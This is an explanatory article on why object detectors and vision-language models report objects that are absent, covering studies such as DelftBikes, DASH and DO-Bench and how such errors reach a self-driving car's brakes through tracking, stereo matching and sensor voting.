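A tile can score 0.6 only if the detector's features make it resemble a rose. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues studied this resemblance in detectors from before deep learning. Those detectors used features called HOG, which record the directions of edges in each small block of the picture but leave out colour and the edges' exact positions. The team wrote a program that turns these features back into pictures. One detector had labelled a patch of sea water "car", and the picture made from that patch's features looked like a car. The same was true of other high-scoring false alarms, including cherries labelled as a person and buses labelled as chairs.

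Vondrick and colleagues concluded that more training pictures or a better learning algorithm would probably not remove these errors, because the features no longer contained the difference between the water and a car. To check this, they had 25 people judge each patch using only its reconstructed picture. They did about as well as the detector at recognizing cars, slightly better with chairs and slightly worse with people. When they saw the original patches, they identified chairs almost perfectly. The reconstructions may exaggerate the likeness somewhat, since the program that made them had learned from photographs to fill in what the features leave out.

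Deep networks learn their own features, so this conclusion doesn't directly apply to them. But Lee, Park and Kang (2026) make a related argument about current detectors in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*. Training a detector to recognise its own classes doesn't require its last layers to preserve what distinguishes an unfamiliar animal from a familiar one. In their example, a detector labels a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. They found that in both Faster R-CNN and a transformer detector, unknown objects were easiest to tell from known ones in the features just before the layers that serve only the known classes.

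### An elephant in the living room

The evidence for a box can also come from outside the object. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of photographs, pasted them into other photographs at many positions, and ran several detectors on the results. When they moved an elephant around a living room, a version of Faster R-CNN sometimes missed it and once labelled it "chair". The detector also stopped detecting a cup and some books elsewhere in the room, and changed a chair's label to "couch". Pasting a bear into a scene made the same detector falsely report a kite, a knife and a mobile phone. Pasting a keyboard near two hot dogs made it falsely report a couch under the table and label one of the hot dogs "teddy bear".

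To measure how common such changes were, Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted objects into 29 pictures, moved them in steps of five pixels, and compared the resulting boxes with those in the original picture. Their score is 1 for a perfect match and falls when boxes move, change label, appear or disappear. The score was below 0.5 at 20.6% of all positions, but at only 4.5% of those where the pasted object covered none of the original boxes. Partly hidden objects therefore accounted for much of the effect. These figures also include missed objects and misplaced boxes, so they are not rates of false detection.

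One explanation for the distant effects is that receptive fields in the deeper layers often extend beyond the box. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a partly visible cat that YOLOv3 labelled "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the box didn't change the label. When they also blacked out everything inside the box that wasn't cat, the label became "cat", and when they filled the area outside the box with random noise, it became "dog". Pixels around the cat, both inside and outside the box, had therefore affected its label.

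Suppression may also spread the effects of a local change. If the pasted object hides part of a chair, the detector may no longer report the chair. A weaker overlapping box that the chair's box would have suppressed can then survive and suppress another box. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose this as a partial explanation but did not test it, and they suspect that interference between features is the main cause.

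Pasting leaves unnaturally sharp edges and creates scenes unlike those the detectors were trained on. The team therefore also copied objects within a single photograph, which avoids strange combinations of objects but still leaves the edges. The detectors labeled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote", and the bottom of a plant near a person's hand as a handbag or a cup. In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, Tsotsos points out that people take a second look when a scene confuses them, while most of these networks pass information in only one direction and cannot go back.

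### Bicycle parts that ought to be there

The effect of expectation is clearest when a detector draws a box where a missing part should be. For *Hallucination in Object Detection*, Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021) collected 10,000 photographs of bicycles, called DelftBikes, and annotated 22 parts in each, such as the saddle, the wheels and the dynamo. They recorded whether each part was intact, damaged, absent or occluded. For absent and occluded parts, they drew a box where the part would most likely be. They trained three detectors on 8,000 of the photographs, using only the parts that were present, and tested them on the other 2,000.

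| Detector | Present parts found (IoU at least 0.5) | Missing parts reported anywhere | Missing parts reported near the expected place (IoU at least 0.1) | Missing parts reported close to the expected place (IoU at least 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 83% | 32% | 28% | 14% |
| RetinaNet | 90% | 79% | 62% | about 20% |
| YOLOv3 | 83% | 77% | 64% | about 20% |

A detector that draws a box at the top of the seat post when the saddle is missing must be using something other than the saddle's leather and outline, such as the frame, the neighbouring parts or the position in the photograph. The bicycles in the collection stand in such similar positions that drawing the average box for each part produces a recognisable bicycle. Most of the boxes for missing parts overlapped the expected place at least slightly. This fits expectation better than texture as the main cause, because texture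 should produce boxes wherever the picture contains a similar surface. Kayhan and colleagues suggest that both position and context contribute, but they did not test them separately.

The percentages probably overstate how often detectors draw boxes around absent parts, because the DelftBikes study counts occluded parts as missing, and these make up about two fifths of the missing group. Some are only partly hidden, and one saddle is under a plastic bag, so a box around it is arguably correct. Editing parts out of photographs, as Guo's group did, avoids this problem. The DelftBikes study also doesn't report the confidence threshold behind these counts, so it is hard to know how many of the boxes a user would have seen.

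RetinaNet falsely detected more than twice as many missing parts as Faster R-CNN, although the two scored similarly on the standard measure of detection accuracy. Kayhan and colleagues explain that low-confidence boxes around absent objects barely affect that measure. They also trained a ResNet-50 to list the parts without locating them. It identified 91% of the parts that were present but also listed 32% of the missing ones, so a network can make this kind of error without drawing boxes.

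### Pictures with none of the detector's classes

Wu and colleagues assembled two sets of 1,000 photographs to count false detections more directly. The photographs should contain none of the classes their detectors were trained to find. One set shows objects that resemble those classes, and the other shows very different objects or backgrounds with no recognisable object. They tested detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 everyday classes, or on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The table gives the number of boxes drawn with confidence above 0.25, which would ideally be zero in every case.

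| Detector | VOC classes, similar objects | VOC classes, different or no objects | BDD100K classes, similar objects | BDD100K classes, different or no objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 946 | 440 | 701 | 666 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2,150 | 1,335 | 2,576 | 1,634 |
| RT-DETR | 2,311 | 1,589 | 3,145 | 1,220 |

In the worst case, RT-DETR drew about three false boxes per photograph, so detectors without a suppression step can also draw boxes around absent things. But the table is not a fair ranking, because a score of 0.25 may not mean the same thing in different designs. A program did the main sorting of the photographs, so some of the boxes counted as false may surround real objects that the program missed.

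These are counts of boxes, so a few photographs with many boxes could account for a large share of them. Montoya and colleagues instead report the share of photographs with at least one box, using an older test collection. Faster R-CNN drew boxes in 64% to 73% of the pictures when trained on the VOC classes, and in 41% to 55% when trained on the BDD100K classes. Some of those boxes were correct, because the team found people and dining tables in pictures that were supposed to contain no known class. Using another detector on one part of the collection, Wu and colleagues estimated that 104 of 1,852 pictures contained known objects. If that is roughly right, correct boxes explain only a small part of these percentages.

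Montoya and colleagues then removed such pictures and found that detectors confused unfamiliar objects with known ones more often when the two were similar, and mostly ignored very different objects. For example, Wu and colleagues collected about 1,000 photographs of horses, and a detector trained on driving scenes drew more than 1,000 boxes labelled "pedestrian" around the animals. The published counts combine pictures of unfamiliar objects with pictures of plain backgrounds, so they don't give a rate for scenes that contain no object.

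Some boxes seem to come from the background. Many of YOLOv10's false "birds" were in green, tree-filled scenes, and heatmaps showed the strongest features on the vegetation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the detector learned to accept either a bird or a bird's usual surroundings, much as classifiers accepted eucalyptus leaves in place of a koala. The heatmaps show where the features inside a box were strong, but not which of them the label depended on. A more direct test would be to blur the leaves and check whether the detector still reports a bird.

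## Do newer vision-language models still report absent objects?

Newer vision-language models still report absent objects, at least on pictures that researchers chose or edited to provoke the error. In the missing-parts test that Guo and colleagues published in July 2026, all ten models made this error often. The cause is harder to identify than in a detector, because these models also contain a language model. A false "yes" can come from a pattern in the picture, from an object that usually appears with the absent one, or from words.

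### From image patches to a "yes"

An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A smaller network converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question, then computes a score called a logit for every word or fragment it could output next. If "Yes" has the highest logit, the answer is normally "Yes". In most current models, the visual tokens come before the question, so they carry information only from the picture, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) explain in *Encoded but Unused*.

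Suppose a user shows a model a picture of an empty vase and asks whether there is a rose. In this simplified example with invented numbers, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" is the sum of two contributions. The picture contributes −1, because it shows no flower. The language model contributes 2, because roses and vases often appear together in its training text. The total is 1, so if the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No", the probability of "Yes" is 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%. With a better image encoder, the picture might contribute −3, and the probability would fall to 27%. Removing the language model's contribution would also lower it to 27%. Since either change prevents the error, an experiment that changes only one part can't rule out the other as a cause.

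This may explain why studies point to different parts of the same model. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) reports the effect of replacing the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. On POPE, a common set of yes-or-no questions about 80 kinds of everyday objects, the model answered 82.2% of questions correctly with a weaker encoder and 86.4% with a stronger one. *NoLan* (2026) instead tests LLaVA-1.5's original encoder alone. When the full model gave a wrong answer about an object, the encoder's output usually still contained enough information to tell whether the object was present.

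Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often a model's visual tokens contain the right information when its answer is wrong. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 pictures. If a model gave the wrong colour for a yellow car, for example, they checked whether the tokens covering the car favoured the word "yellow" over other colours. They estimate that the information was there in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. These percentages don't apply to false detections, because all the objects in the test were present and an absent object has no tokens of its own to inspect.

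### Searching the web for false answers

POPE's 80 kinds of objects are a small sample of what people might ask about. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), who had all worked on *Spurious ImageNet*, searched ReLAION-5B, a web-scale collection of pictures, for 380 classes of objects. They always asked the models "Can you see a … in this image?" and told them to answer only yes or no. The search had four steps for each object.

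1. A language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object, without mentioning the object or its parts. For "hummingbird", the instructions gave a garden full of red flowers as an example.
2. In the text-led search, the program used these descriptions directly. In the image-led search, an image generator first drew a picture from each description, and the program then adjusted the generator's inputs to make the model answer "Yes".
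3. For each description or generated picture, the program retrieved 20 similar real pictures. It kept those for which the model answered "Yes" and the detector OWLv2 had a confidence of at most 0.1 that the object was present.
4. For each picture it kept, the program retrieved 50 more like it, repeated the checks and grouped similar pictures into clusters. A cluster shows that the error recurs and is not an accident of one photograph.

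In the image-led search, the program minimised

L = −log p_yes − log(1 − p_det),

where p_yes is the model's probability of answering "Yes" and p_det is OWLv2's confidence in the object. The first term favours pictures that lead to a "Yes", and the second keeps the generator from simply drawing the object.

Augustin and colleagues ran both searches on three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. They found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. The image-led search found more images than the text-led search (221,700 versus 99,300 for PaliGemma). Rare objects produced more errors than common ones. The totals combine separate searches, so they can include the same image several times, and they don't measure the error rate on ordinary photographs. All three models date from 2024 and are now old.

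To test the automatic check, Augustin and colleagues looked at ten of PaliGemma's images for each object. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. Most mistakes came from a few classes. For example, OWLv2 didn't count trucks or vans as cars, and it missed plush mice. POPE's answer key had more errors when inspected the same way. Of the 137 pictures in which PaliGemma had supposedly reported an absent object, 25.5% contained the object and 22.6% were ambiguous.

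The check also affects which kinds of error the search can find. If a pattern looks enough like an object to raise OWLv2's confidence above 0.1, the program discards the picture, even when the object is absent. It might discard a picture of a leopard-print sofa, for example. The collection may therefore underrepresent errors that come from close visual resemblance and overrepresent those that come from companion objects or words.

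### Beads taken for leopards

One of PaliGemma's clusters consists of pictures of beads in which the model reported a leopard. The image-led search started from a description of cracks in a rock, and its adjustments turned the rock into beads. Real photographs of beads then led to the same false report. Augustin and colleagues point out that shops sell "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern. The beads in the cluster are not of this type, but the model may have learned from captions to connect beads with the word "leopard". Small round shapes packed closely together might also resemble a spotted coat, but nobody tested these explanations against each other.

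Other clusters show things that more obviously accompany the absent object. Police water cannons led to false reports of fireboats, and sheet music led to false reports of cellos. False reports of coral fungus on lichen-covered bark look more like an effect of texture, while false reports of strawberries in images of red and green wreaths suggest an effect of colour.

In some clusters, the object's name seems to cause the error. PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan in pictures of many different mountainsides. The bird lives in mountains, but several peaks in the United States also have "Ptarmigan" in their names. One version of LLaVA-NeXT reported a beehive in portraits of women, perhaps because "beehive" is also a hairstyle. These explanations come from looking at the pictures afterwards. Errors involving words can also start in the image encoder rather than the language model, since many encoders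 learn from captioned pictures and can pick up misleading associations from them.

### Changing the encoder, the language model or the question

Augustin and colleagues also gave the pictures to models that differed in only one main part. The table uses the pictures from PaliGemma's text-led search, except in the last column, which uses ordinary test photographs that contain the object.

| Model | Part that differs | False "yes" | Correct "yes" |
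|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | Language model | 49% | 87% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral | Language model | 31% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3.0 | Language model | 26% | 81% |
| Prismatic with CLIP | Image encoder | 60% | 83% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP | Image encoder | 44% | 77% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion weights | Size of language model | 18% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion weights | Size of language model | 18% | 85% |

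Changing either part made a large difference. Within the first two groups, the models that gave more false answers also gave more correct ones, so some of the difference comes from a general tendency to answer "yes". That tendency can't explain all of it, since Qwen2-VL gave few false answers and many correct ones. Making Qwen2-VL's language model ten times larger did not help on these pictures.

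The wording of the question also mattered, but more for some models than others. When Augustin and colleagues tried 11 wordings on the pictures they had found for each model, the two versions of LLaVA-NeXT still answered "yes" about 80% of the time on average. PaliGemma did so about 87% of the time for "Can a … be seen in the image?" but only 31% for "Is … in the image?". The pictures were the same, so the encoder can't have caused this difference. PaliGemma's training had included the second question, which made its answers to that wording more accurate, but much of the improvement disappeared when the wording changed.

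### A harder test and a partial repair

Augustin and colleagues used these results to build a test called DASH-B. It covers 70 objects, with about 1,300 pictures that lack the object in question and about as many that contain it. Two people checked the pictures without the object. GPT-4o mini correctly answered "no" for about 77% of them, LLaVA-OneVision for 60% and the smaller PaliGemma 2 for 41%. On POPE, LLaVA-OneVision and PaliGemma 2 correctly answered at least 95% of the questions about absent objects. The team had selected pictures that misled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2, so low scores on DASH-B were likely. Still, a model can score almost perfectly on POPE and make many errors on other pictures.

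The team also tried fine-tuning PaliGemma, which means training the existing model further on new examples. For each object, they gave it 200 of the misleading pictures with the answer "No" and 400 pictures of the object with the answer "Yes", none of which came from DASH-B. PaliGemma then correctly answered "no" for 45.9% of the DASH-B pictures without the object, up from 26.4%, but it still gave a false "yes" for more than half of them.

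The effect on its correct "yes" answers is less clear, because the published tables give two figures for the original model on DASH-B, 86.4% and 97.7%, compared with 90.0% for the fine-tuned model. Overall accuracy rose to 68.0% from either 56.4% or 62.0%. If the higher starting figures are right, part of the gain would come from answering "no" more often, whether or not the object is there. On the ordinary test photographs, correct "yes" answers rose from 81.1% to 85.1%, which suggests that the improvement was real.

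An earlier attempt, which used different pictures of the objects, shows the risk more clearly. PaliGemma rejected 77.7% of misleading pictures from clusters it had not trained on, compared with 57.6% in the final version, but its correct "yes" answers on the ordinary photographs fell to 76.0%. The objects in the training pictures were mostly large and prominent, and the model became worse at finding small ones.

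### Missing parts in newer models

Guo and colleagues tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The table shows how often each model gave each answer for the 118 edited photographs. In the last two columns, the prompt also included a simulated detector result in which the part was not found.

| Model | "Clearly visible" | "Hard to see" | "Not visible" (correct) | Correct, detector result given first | Correct, result given after a first answer |
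|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.1% | 2.5% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 16.9% | 58.5% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.2% | 9.3% | 58.5% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.4% | 16.9% | 57.6% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| GLM 4.6V | 46.6% | 0.8% | 52.5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.3% | 24.6% | 49.2% | 61.9% | 52.5% |
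| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 29.7% | 22.0% | 48.3% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 51.7% | 0.8% | 47.5% | 64.4% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 39.8% | 44.1% | 57.6% | 48.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest correct answers, but it called an absent part "clearly visible" less often than any other model. Most of its errors were "hard to see" answers. Both answers are wrong, but someone inspecting a machine might look again after being told that a part is hard to see.

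The detector result helped most models, but only two scores in the last two columns exceed 75%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the errors are deeply embedded and resist outside correction. A more charitable explanation is that the simulated result was only weak evidence that the part was absent, because it reported low confidence and real detectors often miss things. Guo and colleagues tried the result only with the edited photographs, so it is unclear whether it would also have made models deny parts that were there.

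When three models could also crop a picture, change its brightness or contrast, or turn it into pure black and white, their scores rose by at most about five percentage points. A sharper view couldn't have helped with the cropped picture of the aircraft's tail, because the error came from the model's explanation for the missing stabiliser. This is a single case, and other errors may start in the encoder.

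More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5.2 was right 65.3% of the time without reasoning and 57.6% at the highest setting, a difference that could be due to chance. "Clearly visible" answers fell from 26.3% to 20.3%, but "hard to see" answers rose from 8.5% to 22.0%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the false answer is already in the model's knowledge or visual processing before it starts to reason, but their experiments can't show which. The rest of the aeroplane could affect the encoder as a bicycle's frame affects a detector, or it could lead the language model to assume a tail.

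At its default threshold, the detector YOLOE correctly reported no part in 97.4% of the edited photographs, where the part had been removed, but it found the part in only 8% of the originals. When Guo and colleagues lowered the threshold until YOLOE found the part in 69.5% of the originals, it was right about only 54.2% of the edited photographs. OWLv2, another detector, got 65.7% of all the photographs right even at the threshold that gave its best score, while every vision-language model got at least 71%. In one case, after the drain hole was removed from a picture, OWLv2 labelled another hole nearby as the drain, which looks like an effect of local shape.

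Newer models also have difficulty when a question covers several pictures. The *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 36.1% for 29 models. GPT-5 scored 63.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4%. Some of these errors may come from mixing up the pictures. Companies have since replaced several of the models in both tests, so the figures may not describe their current products.

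### A misleading remark from the user

Words in the prompt can cause a false "yes" even when the picture stays the same. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 124 scenes with an image generator, then edited an expected object out of each. They asked models whether the object was there, either neutrally or after a false remark that began "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". Each scene also contained an unexpected object, which they showed in close-up to test whether the model could recognise it.

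The larger of two LLaVA-1.5 models recognised 78.3% of the unexpected objects in close-up, and the smaller one 67.9%. But the larger model scored only 14.0 out of 100 for resisting false remarks, compared with 21.8 for the smaller one. Wang and colleagues found more generally that larger models recognised more objects in the close-ups but did not consistently resist the remarks better. This is good evidence that language alone can change a model's answer. However, the remarks tested pressure from a user, and a model that changes its answer when a user says "I am certain" may not itself associate vases with roses.

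### Mentioning an object without claiming to see it

To count false detections in a written description, researchers first have to decide which mentions claim that an object is present. If a vase is empty, "a vase of roses" is false, but "a vase for roses" may be true. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) separates assertions from four kinds of mention that do not claim the object is present. The description may refer to a picture of the object ("a painting of a ship"), mention the object to explain what something else is for ("a bench for people to sit on"), say that it is absent ("no cars are visible") or mark it as uncertain ("possibly a remote control").

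Hsu and colleagues had five open models each describe 2,000 random photographs from COCO, which POPE also uses. Of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 described as present, 28.2% were absent. For the four newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the figure was between 5.7% and 8.9%. These are the closest figures here to an everyday error rate, and they show a large improvement. The true rates may be lower, because the inspection of POPE's supposed errors showed that COCO's annotations miss some objects.

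An older measure, CHAIR, checks every object named in a description against the annotations and a set of human captions. When a description mentioned an object without claiming it was present, CHAIR still counted the mention as a hallucination about half the time. Such mentions made up about 2% of the hallucinations CHAIR counted for LLaVA-1.5, but 28% to 37% for the newer models, which write more cautiously. A developer could therefore improve a model's CHAIR score by making it hedge less, without reducing its false detections. Hsu and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which mentions were assertions, and its decisions matched those of two human annotators about 91% of the time in a sample of 250.

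Low attention to the picture is poor evidence that a model has stopped using it and is continuing from its own words. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) measured attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is the weight that the language model gives to visual tokens as it writes each word. On average, the model gave less attention to the picture when it wrote words for absent objects than for present ones. But absent objects tend to appear late in a description, and attention falls for all words as the description gets longer. At the same position, the model usually gave the picture as much attention for absent objects as for present ones, or more.

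Hsu and colleagues found better evidence that language plays a part. They trained a program to recognise false assertions using only a language model's processing of the description, without the picture. For the newer models, the program gave a false assertion a higher score than a true one in 82% to 88% of pairs. This fits the idea that models add objects that usually appear in similar descriptions. But the models wrote their descriptions with access to the picture, so the wording may also reflect how weak the visual evidence was.

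## How does a false detection make a car act wrongly?

In a car that drives or brakes by itself, a false detection has to get through several programs between the camera and the brakes before it can have any effect. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated one such car, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, after it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the car's software stage by stage, in unusual detail.

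### From a box to the brakes

Suppose a tree casts a shadow across the lane. The edges of two branches look enough like legs that the car's detector draws a box around them and labels it "pedestrian".

A tracker then links the boxes in successive frames into one object and calculates its speed and direction. Many trackers ignore an object until it has appeared in several frames, so a box that appears in only one frame has no effect. But trackers also keep an object through short gaps, because detectors often miss a real object for a few frames. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops an object only after nine missed detections in a row. If such a tracker were already tracking the shadow as a pedestrian, it would keep the pedestrian for eight frames after the boxes stopped.

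The next stage combines the objects the camera detects with those from other sensors. Uber's car also had radar, which measures distance with radio waves, and lidar, which measures it with laser pulses. A set of priorities determined which sensor's tracking took precedence.

A prediction program then estimated where each object would go from its label and past positions. It generally predicted that a "vehicle" in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. The program gave objects labelled "other" no goal, so it treated them as standing still. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the planning program changed the car's speed or steering, or began an emergency response. A false box can therefore stop a car if it lies in the lane but have no effect if it lies on the pavement.

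*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists three errors besides false detections: missed objects, wrong labels, and wrong values for properties such as position. A car can also brake unnecessarily for a real object that its recognition system mislabels or locates in the wrong place.

### Errors that last from frame to frame

Waiting for several frames works well against errors that come and go. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) gives an example from radar, which can report objects that aren't there, called ghosts, when its signal bounces off other surfaces. A program correctly identified a ghost in two frames but mistook it for a real object in the frame between them. A tracker that waited for a second frame to confirm the object would have ignored it.

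The benefit depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a detector falsely reports a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car brakes only after five of these reports in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that five given consecutive frames are all wrong is 0.01^5, or 1 in 10 billion. But a shadow or printed pattern usually stays in view, so an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely, as with the 24 false roses on the curtain. If an error has a 90% chance of persisting to the next frame, the same chance is 0.01 × 0.9^4, or about 0.66%.

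The table adds the distance that a car covers while it waits, at ten frames per second and 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

| Frames required | Chance of error, independent frames | Chance of error, persistent pattern | Distance covered between first and last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0 m |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.66% | 8 m |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion billion | 0.39% | 18 m |

With 1% of frames wrong, this detector would produce a false run of at least five frames about once in 32 years of continuous driving if the errors were independent, but about 24 times an hour if they were persistent. The error rate per frame is therefore a poor guide to how often a car will brake for nothing. Waiting for ten frames instead of five removes less than half of the persistent errors, and the car travels 10 metres further before reacting to a real pedestrian.

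These numbers are invented, but researchers have seen errors persist in this way. *Learning to Roam Free from Small-Space Autonomous Driving with A Path Planner* (2017) describes a small vehicle that estimated depth from two cameras. When a coloured patch on the ground caused an error in the depth image, the error moved with the patch for a few frames.

### A fence at the wrong distance

A repeated pattern can mislead a pair of cameras even if no program mislabels anything. Stereo cameras photograph the same scene from two positions side by side. As *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) explains, a program then has to find which points in the left and right pictures match, using a formula that scores how well they correspond. The sideways shift between two matching points is the disparity, and nearer objects have a larger one:

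depth = focal length × baseline / disparity,

where the baseline is the distance between the cameras.

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the baseline is 0.3 metres. A fence with a disparity of 10 pixels is 1,000 × 0.3 / 10 = 30 metres away. Its posts look alike and are 15 pixels apart in the picture, so the program may match a post in the left picture with its neighbour in the right one. If it does, the disparity can come out as 25 pixels, and the fence then appears to be 12 metres away.

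If this fence stands on the far side of a junction, a car approaching at 10 metres per second needs to slow by an average of 1.7 metres per second every second to stop in front of it. If the fence appears to be 12 metres away, the required rate rises to 4.2 metres per second every second, which is hard braking.

This is an error in matching, not classification. The detector may have labelled the fence correctly, and training it on more pictures of fences would not change the distance. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out that a large error in position can count as both a false detection and a missed object. Here, the car detects a fence at 12 metres, where there is none, and misses the one at 30 metres.

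The error can also persist if the program waits for more frames. When the car is 20 metres from the fence, the true disparity is 15 pixels and the posts are 22.5 pixels apart, so the same mistake gives a disparity of 37.5 pixels and a distance of 8 metres. The false fence has come closer, as a real one would, but only by 4 metres, while the car has moved 10. A program that compares these two distances could detect the error.

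*Pushbroom Stereo for High-Speed Navigation in Cluttered Environments* (2014) describes a system for small aircraft. The paper states that two cameras alone cannot resolve repeating textures, and that horizontal repeats can create a false obstacle. The system therefore searches the right-hand picture again near each candidate obstacle. If a block of pixels matches well in several places, its distance is unreliable. The designers also accepted missing many points on real obstacles to keep false detections few, because an aircraft might take risks to avoid an obstacle that isn't there.

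Other safeguards work on the whole depth image. *Stereo image de-fencing using smartphones* (2016) names several common ones. Cost aggregation combines the matching scores of neighbouring pixels, and semiglobal matching discourages abrupt changes in depth. A left-right consistency check compares the matches found from each picture and discards those that disagree. These methods may still fail to correct the fence, because all the posts can shift together, and searches from both pictures can pick the same wrong post.

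More context helps because the end of a fence or a broken post is unique. *A Stereo Algorithm for Thin Obstacles and Reflective Objects* (2019) uses a hierarchical method to include more context. A third camera can also help. With a baseline of 0.2 metres, the correct match again gives 30 metres, but a match shifted by one post gives about 9 metres instead of 12, so only the correct distance fits both pairs of cameras.

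Similar problems occur in traffic. *Obstacle detection test in real-word traffic contexts* (2017), a study of emergency braking for motorcycles, found that areas of similar texture produced abrupt, false changes in depth. Subaru's manual for EyeSight, its stereo-camera system, lists fences, walls and shutters with a uniform pattern, such as stripes or brick, among difficult conditions for the system, according to a copy on manuals.online. These obstacles are real, so the entry could refer to the system missing them as well as misjudging their distance.

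### Cameras alone or several sensors

A lidar measures the distance to the fence by timing a pulse of light, so it doesn't need to match posts. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, uses short-range lidars in its latest system to add accurate distances to camera pictures. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless operation at scale. Its lidar supplies the geometry, its cameras supply details such as signs and the colours of traffic lights, and its radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

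These sensors can contradict only some of a camera's false detections. Lidar would find flat road where the detector reports the shadow as a pedestrian. But if the detector responds to a life-size photograph of a person on the back of a van, lidar would confirm that something solid is there and might not show that it isn't a person. *Conquering Ghosts* (2022) lists vehicle-like figures in the scene among the causes of false detections, along with reflections, poor light and bad weather.

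Tesla's Full Self-Driving system relies on cameras alone, without radar, lidar or high-definition maps, according to a profile of Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice-president of AI, published with a recording of his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). A camera-only car can still check a detection against other cameras and later frames. But these checks use the same kind of evidence, so a convincing pattern may cause several of them to fail at once.

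A car with several sensors needs a rule for how many must agree before it acts. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes a majority rule for three sensing subsystems, in which a situation is treated as safe if at least two of them classify it as safe. A "ghost" is a safe situation that the system mistakes for a dangerous one, and a "miss" is the reverse.

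Suppose each subsystem produces a ghost in one of every 1,000 situations and a miss equally often. If their errors are independent, the rules compare as follows.

| The car treats a situation as dangerous if | Ghosts | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any one subsystem does | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| At least two do | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| All three do | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |

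The majority rule gives low rates of both errors, but its advantage depends on the subsystems making errors independently, as it does with frames. If a ghost in one subsystem gave each of the others a 10% chance of making the same error, the majority rule could produce up to 3 ghosts in 10,000, a hundred times as many as with independent errors. The Mobileye paper explicitly assumes that errors are roughly independent, because otherwise developers would need more than a billion hours of driving to validate the system. It compares this to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a plan to build two completely separate self-driving systems, so that one can complete the task if the other fails.

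### When one network does most of the work

In the chain described above, each stage passes on a list of objects that engineers can inspect. An end-to-end model instead uses a single network that learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Elluswamy contrasted Tesla's end-to-end network with most competitors' modular systems, which separate perception, planning and control.

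In such a network, a shadow could make the car brake even if no program labelled it "pedestrian". Engineers might then find no false box in the records, only braking with no obvious cause. But training on driving could also teach the network to ignore shadows that human drivers ignore. Neither the profile nor the article includes measurements showing which effect is greater.

An end-to-end model can still report objects. *EMMA* (2024), a research model from Waymo built on a language model such as Gemini, turns camera data into a planned path, a set of objects or a map of the road, depending on the prompt. Training on all three tasks together improved its results on each. However, the path and the objects are separate outputs, so a misleading pattern may have influenced the path even when the list of objects is correct.

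Waymo's driving system combines the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts train together and exchange learned numbers, as in an end-to-end network. The model also produces explicit objects and road features, which other programs can check. One part quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. Another, a vision-language model, uses camera data to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route even if the lane is clear.

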